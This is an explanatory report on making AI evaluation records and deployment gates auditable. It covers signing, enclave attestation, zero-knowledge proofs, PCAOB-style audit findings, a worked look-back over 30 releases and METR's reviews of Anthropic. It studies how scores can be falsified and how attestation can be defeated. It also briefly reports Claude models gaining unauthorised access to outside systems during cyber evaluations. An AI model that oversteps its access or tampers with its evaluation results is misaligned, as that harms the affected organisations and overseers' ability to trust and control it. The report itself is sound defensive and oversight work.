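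### Existing formats for test results and models

Developers can use an existing file format for signed evaluation results. The in-toto framework for recording how people build and check software defines signed statements for common purposes, including test results. Its test-result format has fields for the overall result, the configuration, a web address, and the names of the tests that passed, failed or produced warnings.

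The statement format has no field for a success rate, which may be an advantage. M-12's statement would list 102 tasks as passed and 398 as failed, and the gate would count them itself. The overall result needs more care, because "passed" normally describes a desirable outcome in software testing, but here it means that M-12 completed a dangerous task.

Signing is already in regular use for models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common standard for signing and presents it as a defence against tampered models. NVIDIA has used the standard since March 2025 for all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Users can check the signatures with a free Python package, as NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains.

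A large model consists of many files, so CoSAI recommends signing one list with a hash of each file. NVIDIA's signature shows that the files came from NVIDIA unaltered, but it doesn't cover evaluation scores, which would need a separate statement.

### Running the evaluation in protected hardware

An ordinary signature doesn't protect against tampering with the runner. An administrator who controls the runner's machine could change the program in memory so that it counts 92 successes, and the signing service would sign that count.

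A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts. It is meant to stop even the machine's administrator from reading or changing what happens inside. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the loaded code and signs this hash, called a measurement, with a key that software cannot extract. An outsider can then check that the enclave started with the approved evaluation code. This process is called remote attestation.

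The hardware's signature can also cover the result. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes a small demonstration on one workstation, which combined the hash of an outcome with a fresh nonce and included both in a signed statement about the machine's state. All four test cases came out as intended, but the security chip was simulated in software and the model's measurement was a placeholder, so the experiment tested the protocol and not the hardware.

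### "Attestable Audits"

The fullest test of the idea for AI evaluations is by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*. They wanted a developer to be able to keep its weights secret, and an auditor to keep its test questions secret, while outsiders could still verify the result. Their design has three steps:

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the enclave, an enclave makes a smaller, quantised copy and signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions.
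2. **Audit.** The developer and the auditor each send encrypted files to a fresh enclave. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the signing. It then publishes a single overall result in a public log, with a signed statement linking it to the model and the test.
3. **Use.** Another enclave loads a model for the public and refuses to continue if its hash doesn't match the audited one. Users receive a signed statement that links their prompt and the answer to the audit result.

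The third step goes further than a deployment gate, because it keeps checking the model after release.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions (MMLU), summaries and toxic content. The enclaves had no GPU, so the model ran slowly on CPUs.

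| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, 4-bit model | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The paper reports a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this ratio matches the second row, which has no enclave. By the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. A run of 60 million tokens, as in the earlier billing example, would cost about $3,500 instead of $72. That price might be tolerable, but one enclave would take more than a year to finish the run. The researchers expect GPUs that support enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

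The accuracy column matters more for M-12. The 4-bit model in the enclave scored 7.5 percentage points lower than the 16-bit model on the GPU, which would be about 37 tasks in 500. The researchers attribute the gap to lower precision and a smaller context size. If M-12's developer tested a compressed copy in an enclave but released the full model, the gate could receive a properly attested score that was much too low. The signed link between the two versions proves only that one was made from the other.

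The first three rows also differ from each other by up to 4 points, or 20 tasks, although they use the same compressed model. The paper attributes this to randomness in the model's answers. The hardware could attest to all three numbers, even though the largest difference between them exceeds M-12's margin of eight tasks.

The paper describes a signed statement that covers the audit result, but its pseudocode signs only the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes the result separately. Someone could then change the published result from 20.4% to 18.4% without invalidating the signature. Engineers who implement the scheme need to have the hardware sign the result too.

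An evaluation of cyberattacks would also be harder to isolate than a set of multiple-choice questions, because M-12 attacks target machines over a network. If those machines are outside the enclave, whoever runs them can make the attacks fail.

### A public manifest for grant evaluation

A signed measurement is useful only if the person checking it knows what the correct value is. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) addresses this problem for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant proposals. The agencies want to keep the model and scoring criteria secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to the model, but applicants want to know that everyone was judged by the same criteria.

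In this design, the agency publishes a reference manifest when it adopts its policy. The manifest contains hashes of the approved model, criteria, prompt template and software. The agency signs it and stores it in a public log, so it can't quietly change the definition of a correct evaluation later. For each proposal, an enclave then produces a signed bundle with hashes of the submission, the model's input and the output. Anyone with the bundle and the manifest can check five things:

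1. The hardware's signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer.
2. The measurement matches the manifest.
3. The output matches its hash, so nobody has changed it.
4. The hash of the submission matches the file that the applicant sent.
5. The timestamp comes from a trusted authority and is earlier than any dispute.

M-12's developer could publish a manifest of hashes for its 500 tasks and its scorer before the run. The hashes would not reveal the dangerous tasks, but if someone raised the scorer's cutoff from 0.5 to 0.8 after a bad result, the new scorer would not match its published hash. As DIB-Bench showed, the manifest would also have to list every component that affects the result.

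In the fourth check, a program removes hidden text that might contain instructions to the model before a proposal enters the enclave, and the system records hashes of the proposal from before and after. A similar check is useful in evaluations, where a program turns task files into prompts. If that program cut off the second half of each task, M-12 would fail many of them, and no one could tell why from hashes of the task files alone. The record should therefore include a hash of what the model received.

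Bicakci acknowledges that a biased model or flawed criteria would pass all five checks, because attestation shows only that the approved model and criteria processed the unaltered input. An agency also has a conflict of interest if it maintains the manifest that outsiders use to check the agency, so Bicakci would prefer a regulator, a standards body or a group of organisations to hold the manifest. For an internal gate, the developer's internal audit team might be independent enough. Bicakci gives no measurements of overhead and advises agencies to measure it in their own systems.

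### Can anyone trust the hardware?

An enclave means the auditor doesn't have to trust the machine's administrator, but must trust the company that made the hardware. Song objects that this means trusting the maker's root keys, its firmware and its defences against side channels, which are clues that leak from a computation, such as its timing. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, Amazon both supplied the protected hardware and ran the cloud service around it.

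Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks published from 2021 to 2025 that exploited patterns in encrypted memory, malicious interrupts (signals that make a processor pause its work), and memory addresses that secretly overlapped. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that current systems also typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. A developer that evaluates M-12 in its own data centre has the physical access needed for such attacks.

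According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), attestation does not protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation infrastructure. Using attestation at commercial scale would also require a key management system that did not yet exist for AI.

One technical defense is to refuse results from enclave software versions with known flaws, which a gate can do because the measurement covers the software. *AViD Workshop 2026* suggests physical enclosures and tamper detection, which would make a secret attack more expensive. An auditor could also require the same evaluation on hardware from two makers, so that an attacker would have to break both to fake matching results. However, Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the weights and test questions less safe, since breaking either one's hardware would expose them.

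How much the objection matters depends on who might cheat. An engineer who could change 102 to 92 in a text editor is much less likely to attack an encrypted processor, so an enclave gives good protection against most insiders. It gives much less protection against a government or company that runs its own data centre and is determined to deceive outsiders. The workshop report says attestations from trusted hardware are probably not enough on their own against a state that controls the data centre, and suggests adding outside measurements, such as power use.

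Model size is a more immediate obstacle. According to the workshop report, current systems are typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an output without relying on trusted hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights; the commitment works much like a hash. After a run, the developer produces a proof that a model with those weights gave a particular output for a particular prompt. Anyone can check the proof without rerunning the model or learning the weights.

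Such proofs used to be far too expensive for large models, but the cost has fallen quickly. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. This takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Anthropic's FlashProve, which also appeared in November 2026, handles a model with 400 billion parameters. Song puts its proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary eight-GPU system needs to process the same input.

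A 60-million-token evaluation split into 4,096-token requests would need about 14,600 proofs. At Sable's rate, they would cost roughly $940 and take 16 days on one GPU, or less time on several. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge yet. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, and a second evaluation of the same size would bring the total above that number. FlashProve does hide the weights.

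Both systems prove the output of an integer version of the model, because ordinary floating-point results can vary slightly with the hardware and the order of calculations. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 1.4 points below the original on MMLU. On M-12's test, a 1.4-point drop would equal seven tasks, nearly the whole margin. The proof would be exact, but it would apply to a slightly different model from the one released unless the developer released the integer version.

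Song tries to avoid this by proving randomly chosen parts of the original floating-point computation. The default settings tolerate errors in just under half of the computation or the generated tokens in each response. This can catch a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model, but not someone who changes only the few tokens that contain M-12's final answer. Lowering the tolerance to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073.

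These systems prove only what the model produced, which is just one part of an evaluation. If M-12 sends a command to a target machine, the proof doesn't cover the machine's reply. The scorer would need its own proof, or the auditor could rerun the scorer on the proved outputs. A proof also can't show that the developer disclosed every run.

### Who signs evaluation results now

Signing and hardware attestation have hardly reached the evaluation services that developers buy. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 10 September 2026) examined AWS Bedrock, OpenAI's Evals platform and Google's Vertex AI, and found that all three could report evaluation results but none signed them. OpenAI had scheduled Evals to shut down on 30 November.

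The companies have some of the necessary technology. Google and Amazon offer protected hardware, but Ansari found that neither made it available through its main service for running models. Anthropic and Google sign parts of a model's reasoning so that their own systems can recognise it when a customer sends it back. Those signatures don't cover evaluation scores and aren't designed for outsiders to check.

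Ansari classes cryptographically attested evaluation results as needing more research, a category for work roughly 5 to 10 years away. That may be right for a complete system that outsiders could trust, but it is too pessimistic for an ordinary signature on a record, which needs only existing tools. Ansari puts zero-knowledge proofs for the largest models in the same category, with costs orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability. That estimate looks dated given the systems published two months later, though they are still expensive.

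If M-12's developer uses a service that doesn't sign results, the developer's own runner can download the result and sign it as soon as the evaluation ends. The signature would reveal any change made after the download. To check for earlier changes, the auditor would have to compare the signed copy with the service's copy and test who could have edited the service's copy.

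## What follows when a gate has read untested or editable data

Suppose an auditor learns that a gate has approved 30 releases in ten months, that nobody ever tested the evaluation records behind them, and that 31 people could change those records without leaving a trace. The auditor can't yet say that any release was wrong. Untested records and unprotected records are different problems that lead to different conclusions.

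### No basis for reliance, and a flaw in the design

If nobody has tested the gate's inputs, the auditor has no grounds for relying on the gate's decisions or for calling them wrong. Financial auditors report controls they couldn't test differently from controls they found ineffective. Under the PCAOB's AS 2201, an auditor who can't carry out the necessary procedures must withdraw or issue a disclaimer, which states that the auditor expresses no opinion (paragraphs .74 and .C3). An auditor who finds a serious enough weakness issues an adverse opinion, which states that the company's controls are not effective.

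A disclaimer shouldn't list the procedures the auditor completed, because the list might overshadow the disclaimer (.C4). A developer could easily make this mistake by writing "The auditor checked the gate's code, threshold and launch history", which sounds like approval even if the developer adds that nobody checked the scores.

Records that people can edit without a trace justify a stronger conclusion, that the gate has a deficiency in design. A control has such a deficiency if it would miss its objective even when it operates as designed (.A3). If someone changes 107 successes to 92 and the storage system doesn't keep the old value, the gate can work as intended and still release the wrong model. Fixing this requires new permissions or new storage. If the system sends an alert about every edit but nobody reads the alerts, the deficiency is in operation, and the fix is to have someone read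 them.

An auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is ineffective than to conclude that it works (.47). If the auditor changes a dummy record and the system doesn't log the change, that one test establishes the design flaw, provided the real system has the same settings. If the system refuses the edit, the test shows only that it blocks that one way of changing a record.

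### Severity depends on what could have happened

The PCAOB judges a deficiency by whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss an error, and by how large that error could be (.63). Severity does not depend on whether an error has occurred (.64). The worst grade is a "material weakness". For a deployment gate, that would mean a reasonable possibility that the gate releases a model the policy should stop and that nobody notices in time.

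The auditor doesn't have to quantify that possibility, but does have to consider how deficiencies combine (.65). Write access for 31 people might be tolerable if the storage system kept every old version. If only two people had access and neither gained from a launch, the missing old versions might be tolerable too. Together, the two flaws let many people change a score with little risk of discovery.

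The same flaw can be trivial in a data field that the gate never reads. If the 31 people could edit only a comment, for example, they couldn't affect a release.

The PCAOB also asks what level of assurance would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs (.70), a test that works well for gates. A head of safety could ask whether they would approve M-12 knowing that twelve people on the launch team could have entered its score by hand.

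According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic revised a past risk rating for non-novel chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in its controls, an eleven-month lapse in a classifier.

Under paragraph .B9, auditors can't infer that a control works because they found no errors, but they should consider that clean history when they assess risk. If none of a developer's 30 releases caused harm, that record can therefore affect how much testing the auditor does, but it can't replace the testing.

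Even if the auditor rebuilt all 30 scores and found every decision correct, the gate could still be unreliable. If each release had a 9.5% chance of a wrong decision, all 30 decisions would still be correct about one time in 20. The clean history would also be a poor guide to a future launch in which someone had an unusually strong reason to change the score.

### Compensating controls

A deficiency is less serious if another control would catch the same error. The PCAOB counts such a compensating control only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect an error that could be material (.68). For M-12's gate, the compensating control has to catch a false score before the release, even if the score is wrong by only a few tasks.

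A launch review usually isn't precise enough to catch an edited result, and adding reviewers doesn't help when they all rely on the same unverified number. If someone changes the count in M-12's evaluation record from 107 to 92 before the review, five senior people could study the record for an hour and approve it, because all five would see 92.

| Possible compensating control | Would it catch a change from 107 to 92? |
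|---|---|
| Launch committee reads the evaluation record | No, the committee sees only 92 |
| Program recounts a protected log and reports differences above 5 percentage points | No, the difference is 3 points |
| Program recounts a protected log and blocks the release for any difference | Yes |
| Outside evaluator runs 500 other tasks and gets 107 | Probably not, because two accurate scores can easily differ by 15 |
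| Team watches for misuse after the launch | Not before the release |

Compensating controls need testing as well. The PCAOB's 2013 alert lists failures to evaluate known deficiencies among the problems that inspectors often cited. It also describes firms that relied too heavily on management reviews and other after-the-fact checks without asking whether these addressed the risk. An auditor could put a false total in a test record and see whether the recounting program blocks the release.

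Under AS 2201, the auditor's procedures are not part of the company's internal control (.A5), so the auditor's own work doesn't count as a compensating control. If the auditor catches a false score that the developer's controls would have missed, this is evidence that those controls are inadequate.

### A look-back over 30 releases

Once the auditor has found the design flaw, the developer needs to know whether any of the 30 releases relied on a false score. Suppose the evaluation runner copied each log to separate storage as soon as the run ended, and none of the 31 people could change those copies. The auditor could then rebuild the scores:

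1. List the releases from the pipeline's history, so that a release with a missing record stays on the list.
2. Confirm that each protected log dates from the end of the official run and contains all 500 tasks.
3. Count the successes with a newly written script.
4. Compare the rebuilt count with the recorded one, and apply the policy's threshold of 20%.

In this invented case, 26 recorded scores match the logs and four do not.

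| Release | Recorded successes | Rebuilt successes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 releases | Same as the log | Same as the record | Stands |
| Release 7 | 41 | 43 | Stands |
| Release 15 | 77 | 74 | Stands |
| Release 21 | 88 | 97 | Stands, with a margin of 3 instead of 12 |
| Release 24 | 94 | 103 | Reversed, because 20.6% is above the limit |

The correction to Release 21 matters even though the decision stands. If an expert had checked a random sample of the release's failures and found no scoring errors, a sample of 90 would have been enough for a margin of 12. A margin of three would require a sample of 254, so the check of 90 would no longer support the release.

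The flaw would be a material weakness even if all 30 scores had matched, because many people could have reversed a release decision without being detected. Release 24 strengthens the case because the PCAOB's indicators of material weakness include a material error that an auditor finds and the company's own controls would not have detected (.69). An effective control can lapse occasionally (.48), but this gate had no protection in place.

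The errors are weak evidence of deliberate manipulation. Three of the four made release more likely. If each error were equally likely to raise or lower the chance of release, at least three of four would raise it about 31% of the time. The auditor should look into how each record went wrong, but shouldn't accuse the launch team on this evidence.

Release 24 should not have shipped without extra safeguards, so the developer should switch them on now, before any rerun of the evaluation. The policy gave the model no exemption at 103. Because that score is close to the limit, a second run could easily score below 100, and waiting for it would be another way of repeating a test until it passes. The developer can turn the safeguards off later if the model passes a new run planned in advance.

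If the model's weights are public, the developer can't add safeguards to copies that other people have already downloaded, but it can still correct the published score and warn users. It should also look for later decisions that relied on the false result, such as skipping a test for a new model because it seemed no more capable than Release 24.

**The finding.** The auditor should tell management and the board in writing, preferably before the gate approves another model. The main paragraph could read:

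> From January to October, 31 people could change evaluation records without leaving a trace, and the developer had no control that would have detected a change. The gate's controls were therefore not effective in this period. Counts rebuilt from protected logs are below the policy limit for 29 of the 30 releases. The gate should have stopped the other, release 24, which had 103 successes, not the recorded 94. Four records were incorrect, and the evidence does not show how the errors arose. The auditor did not test whether the scorer marked each task correctly.

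The last sentence matters because the look-back checked only whether the records matched the logs. If the scorer had missed successes, both would have contained the same wrong count.

Fixing the permissions doesn't immediately justify a clean report. The PCAOB expects a new control to be in effect long enough for the auditor to test its design and operation (.53). For a gate, this might mean observing how it handles several releases and some deliberately false records.

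### The same look-back without protected logs

If the same 31 people could also edit the logs, a recount would prove very little. The auditor might find that all 30 records agree with their logs, but anyone who changed a record could have changed the log to match.

The finding about the control stays the same, because the missing protection is itself the evidence. The finding about the releases changes:

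> The gate's controls were not effective in this period. The auditor could not obtain a reliable copy of the original results and so expresses no opinion on whether the 30 release decisions were correct.

The statement "The auditor found no errors in the 30 releases" would be true but very misleading. Under AS 2201, an auditor who disclaims an opinion must still describe any material weakness found during the audit (.C5).

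Copies of the original result may survive elsewhere. If the runner automatically posted "103 of 500" to a staff chat when the run ended, and nobody could edit the message, it would contradict the recorded 94. A dashboard screenshot would help only if someone took it before the change. The auditor should look for these copies before the systems holding them delete old data.

The developer could then restore the extra safeguards on all models still in use, starting with those that have the most users or the narrowest recorded margins. Each model would then get one new run on fresh tasks, with no retries. The new score helps show whether the model needs safeguards now, which is the more urgent question, though it can't show whether the old score was accurate to within a few tasks.

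For the 21 retired models, rerunning might not be worth the cost. Their original scores would then remain unverified, and the developer should say so wherever it has published them.

### Kobe Steel's altered inspection data

Kobe Steel, a Japanese manufacturer, had to do this kind of look-back on physical products. In March 2018, the company reported that staff had falsified inspection data for products that fell short of public standards or customers' specifications, then shipped them as if they conformed (Kobe Steel, 2018). Some staff had invented results for products they never measured. The affected goods included aluminium for cars and aircraft, copper tubes for air conditioning, and steel powder.

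Kobe Steel's divisions first inspected their own shipments from September 2016 to August 2017. Head office also carried out an emergency audit, according to the company's *Key Facts Revealed by the Independent Investigation Committee’s Investigation*. In October 2017 the company announced that 525 customers had received nonconforming products.

That count was incomplete. An outside committee, chaired by a former senior prosecutor, checked the self-inspections and found new cases. By March 2018 Kobe Steel had added 163 customers to the count, although some may have been counted twice. One copper-tube subsidiary first reported 23 affected customers, and the later investigation added 88. A developer that asks each evaluation team to review its own past records could miss cases in the same way.

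Kobe Steel then had to check whether the products were safe, since a part with a false inspection result is not necessarily dangerous. It contacted customers and carried out what it called safety verification. By March 2018 it had completed this for 520 of the first 525 customers and 129 of the later 163. Its copper-alloy business had finished only one of 29 new cases. The same two-part approach suits Release 24. Correcting its score takes minutes, but finding out whether anyone misused the model could take months.

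The company's explanation of the causes is fairly candid:

- Inspection processes made it possible to falsify or fabricate data.
- Staff wrongly assumed that they could ship products below specification if these had no safety problem. An engineer who decides that 103 successes is close enough to 99 would be making a similar judgement.
- Two executive officers knew about the practice and did not report it. A third, who learned of it in April 2017, decided to phase it out gradually.
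- Management had found similar conduct before and had not acted forcefully enough, and internal audits did not go far enough.

Kobe Steel planned to automate the recording of test data and to reduce how often one person enters data alone. It also planned to use a single shipping standard, because having both internal standards and customer specifications had created opportunities for misconduct. It set up a quality department at head office in January 2018 (Kobe Steel, 2018) and promised more outside directors. An independent committee gave its final opinion on the company's progress a year later (Kobe Steel, *Notice on the Receipt of the Final Opinion*, 2019).

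Automated recording would probably help an AI developer most, because it removes the step in which someone can type a different number. But it has to save scores to protected storage, or staff could change them afterwards.

### When a search misses a case

AI developers have already had to search old evaluation logs for incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

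Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts so that it could disclose the incidents quickly, but the agent missed a set. The company discovered this in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

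Finding known cases again is a useful test of a search, and an auditor could run a similar test by planting false records among the 30 releases. But four cases are too few to show precisely how often a search finds an incident. A search that caught each incident 47% of the time would still catch all four about one time in 20. The known cases may also be easier to find than the unknown ones.

### What METR could check at Anthropic

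An outside reviewer must often start with the developer's own information. METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much access to that information can vary, and how a reviewer can word a conclusion to reflect the access it had.

In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models could automate research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this. METR relied instead on evidence that appeared after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The evaluations are much stronger evidence than the lack of reports, for the reason given in paragraph .B9. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report and other materials for another review, *Review of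 the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

Two later reviews examined Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's pre-publication review.

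METR had much better access for its November work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, about fifteen staff interviews, and internal data on benchmarks, computing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

The extra access affected what METR could conclude. Anthropic's public report had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded 2. Using figures in that version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. This recalculation, in the auditor's sense, showed how close the implied speed-up was to 2, but not whether the underlying figures were right.

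In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A deployment gate needs to keep these two questions separate, because a model can be safe enough in practice and still be over the limit that should trigger extra precautions.

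Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers at least know which parts they have to take on trust.

METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 also depended partly on assurances from the developer. The PCAOB requires financial auditors to obtain such assurances in writing from management, and treats a refusal to provide them as a restriction on the audit (.75 and .76). But it says that asking questions alone is not enough to conclude that a control works (.50). If OpenAI's managers sign a statement about how they trained a model, they become responsible for the statement's accuracy, but someone still has to test whether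 it is true.

Anthropic has a reasonable argument for its redactions. In a letter to a UK parliamentary committee on 4 December, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic therefore refused to give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

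Financial auditors handle confidential information, and the public sees their opinion but not the client's ledgers. Readers accept this partly because the auditors follow published standards and the PCAOB inspects their work. METR has no common standard for AI audits to follow and no inspector to check its work, so its readers have less to rely on when a developer removes the evidence.

### The White House accord

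Six large companies have now promised to hire outside auditors. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House's voluntary AI accord in September 2026 and agreed on dates in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An in-house safety team, an outside auditor, and a published timetable for technical safety controls |
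| 31 January 2027 | Minimum company standards for those controls and, if possible, a compliance review by independent board members |

The commitments set no date by which the auditors must finish their work.

It isn't clear whether the external auditor will examine evaluation data. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the auditor will "monitor model safety", which could easily include evaluation results. The internal controls have the narrower purpose of monitoring the alignment of models in critical areas, so that models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. The published wording doesn't cover who can edit a score or whether a gate's inputs are complete and accurate.

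A company could therefore meet the January date with good controls over what its models do but no controls over the records of how they performed. An auditor who used those records to monitor safety would be relying on untested information.

The companies are to hire auditors a month before the deadline for minimum standards, so an auditor may start without a finished standard to test against. That could be an advantage if the contract gives the auditor access to original logs, permissions and launch histories from the beginning. If it provides only summary reports, the auditor may have to disclaim an opinion on the evaluation results.

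### Is this too slow or expensive?

Developers may object that financial auditors work on annual accounts, while an AI company might release a model every few weeks. If every release needed months of checking, the company would lose customers to less careful rivals, and its staff would look for ways around the gate.

This is a good argument against copying a financial audit in full, but the PCAOB doesn't expect auditors to test everything equally. They don't need to test controls whose failure could not lead to a material error (.11). The 2013 alert explains that the standard is meant to avoid unnecessary procedures.

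Many of the checks on a gate can run automatically on every release. Comparing hashes, recounting successes and looking for missing tasks take minutes once someone has written the programs. Expert judgement takes the most time, and the amount needed can depend on the margin. The table repeats M-12's sampling calculation for other margins, again with 95% confidence and half an hour per transcript.

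| Recorded successes out of 500 | Missed successes that would stop the release | Failures to regrade, if none is wrong | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 17 | 8.5 |
| 60 | 40 | 31 | 15.5 |
| 84 | 16 | 70 | 35 |
| 92 | 8 | 127 | 63.5 |
| 98 | 2 | 312 | 156 |

Three experts could finish the check for M-12, which had 92 successes, in about three working days. One expert could check a release with 20 successes in little more than a day. At 98 successes, the developer might do better to accept the extra safeguards than to pay for 156 hours of regrading.

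Someone who entered a falsely low score would reduce the amount of regrading, but the auditor would probably still detect the change. If a person changed 107 successes to 20, the auditor would regrade only 17 failures instead of 127. But the 480 recorded failures would include 87 false ones, and a random sample of 17 would have only about a 3% chance of missing them all. Larger changes are easier to detect. This check works only if the model's original outputs are in protected storage, so the developer has to fix the access problem before it can safely reduce the regrading.

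The developer should check every time that the record belongs to the right model, because the margin doesn't show this. The other checks should depend on the stakes as well as the margin. The automated checks can be enough for a gate that sends a model to ten internal testers, but a gate that makes a model's weights public should get the full set even at a wide margin, because nobody can recall the files. The PCAOB also wants auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them (.61). The developer could similarly run the full set on an occasional low-risk release picked at random.

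A small developer may not have enough staff to separate the people who run evaluations from the people who want to launch. The PCAOB accepts that smaller companies can meet the same objective with different controls (.42). A team of five engineers could, for instance, send each log to an outside organisation as soon as the run ends.

Even with these savings, some releases will be delayed, which can hurt customers who would benefit from the model. For M-12, the delay does less harm than it seems, because the gate determines only whether the model can ship without extra safeguards. The developer can release M-12 with the safeguards on the first day, finish checking the 127 failures that week, and switch the safeguards off if the result holds.
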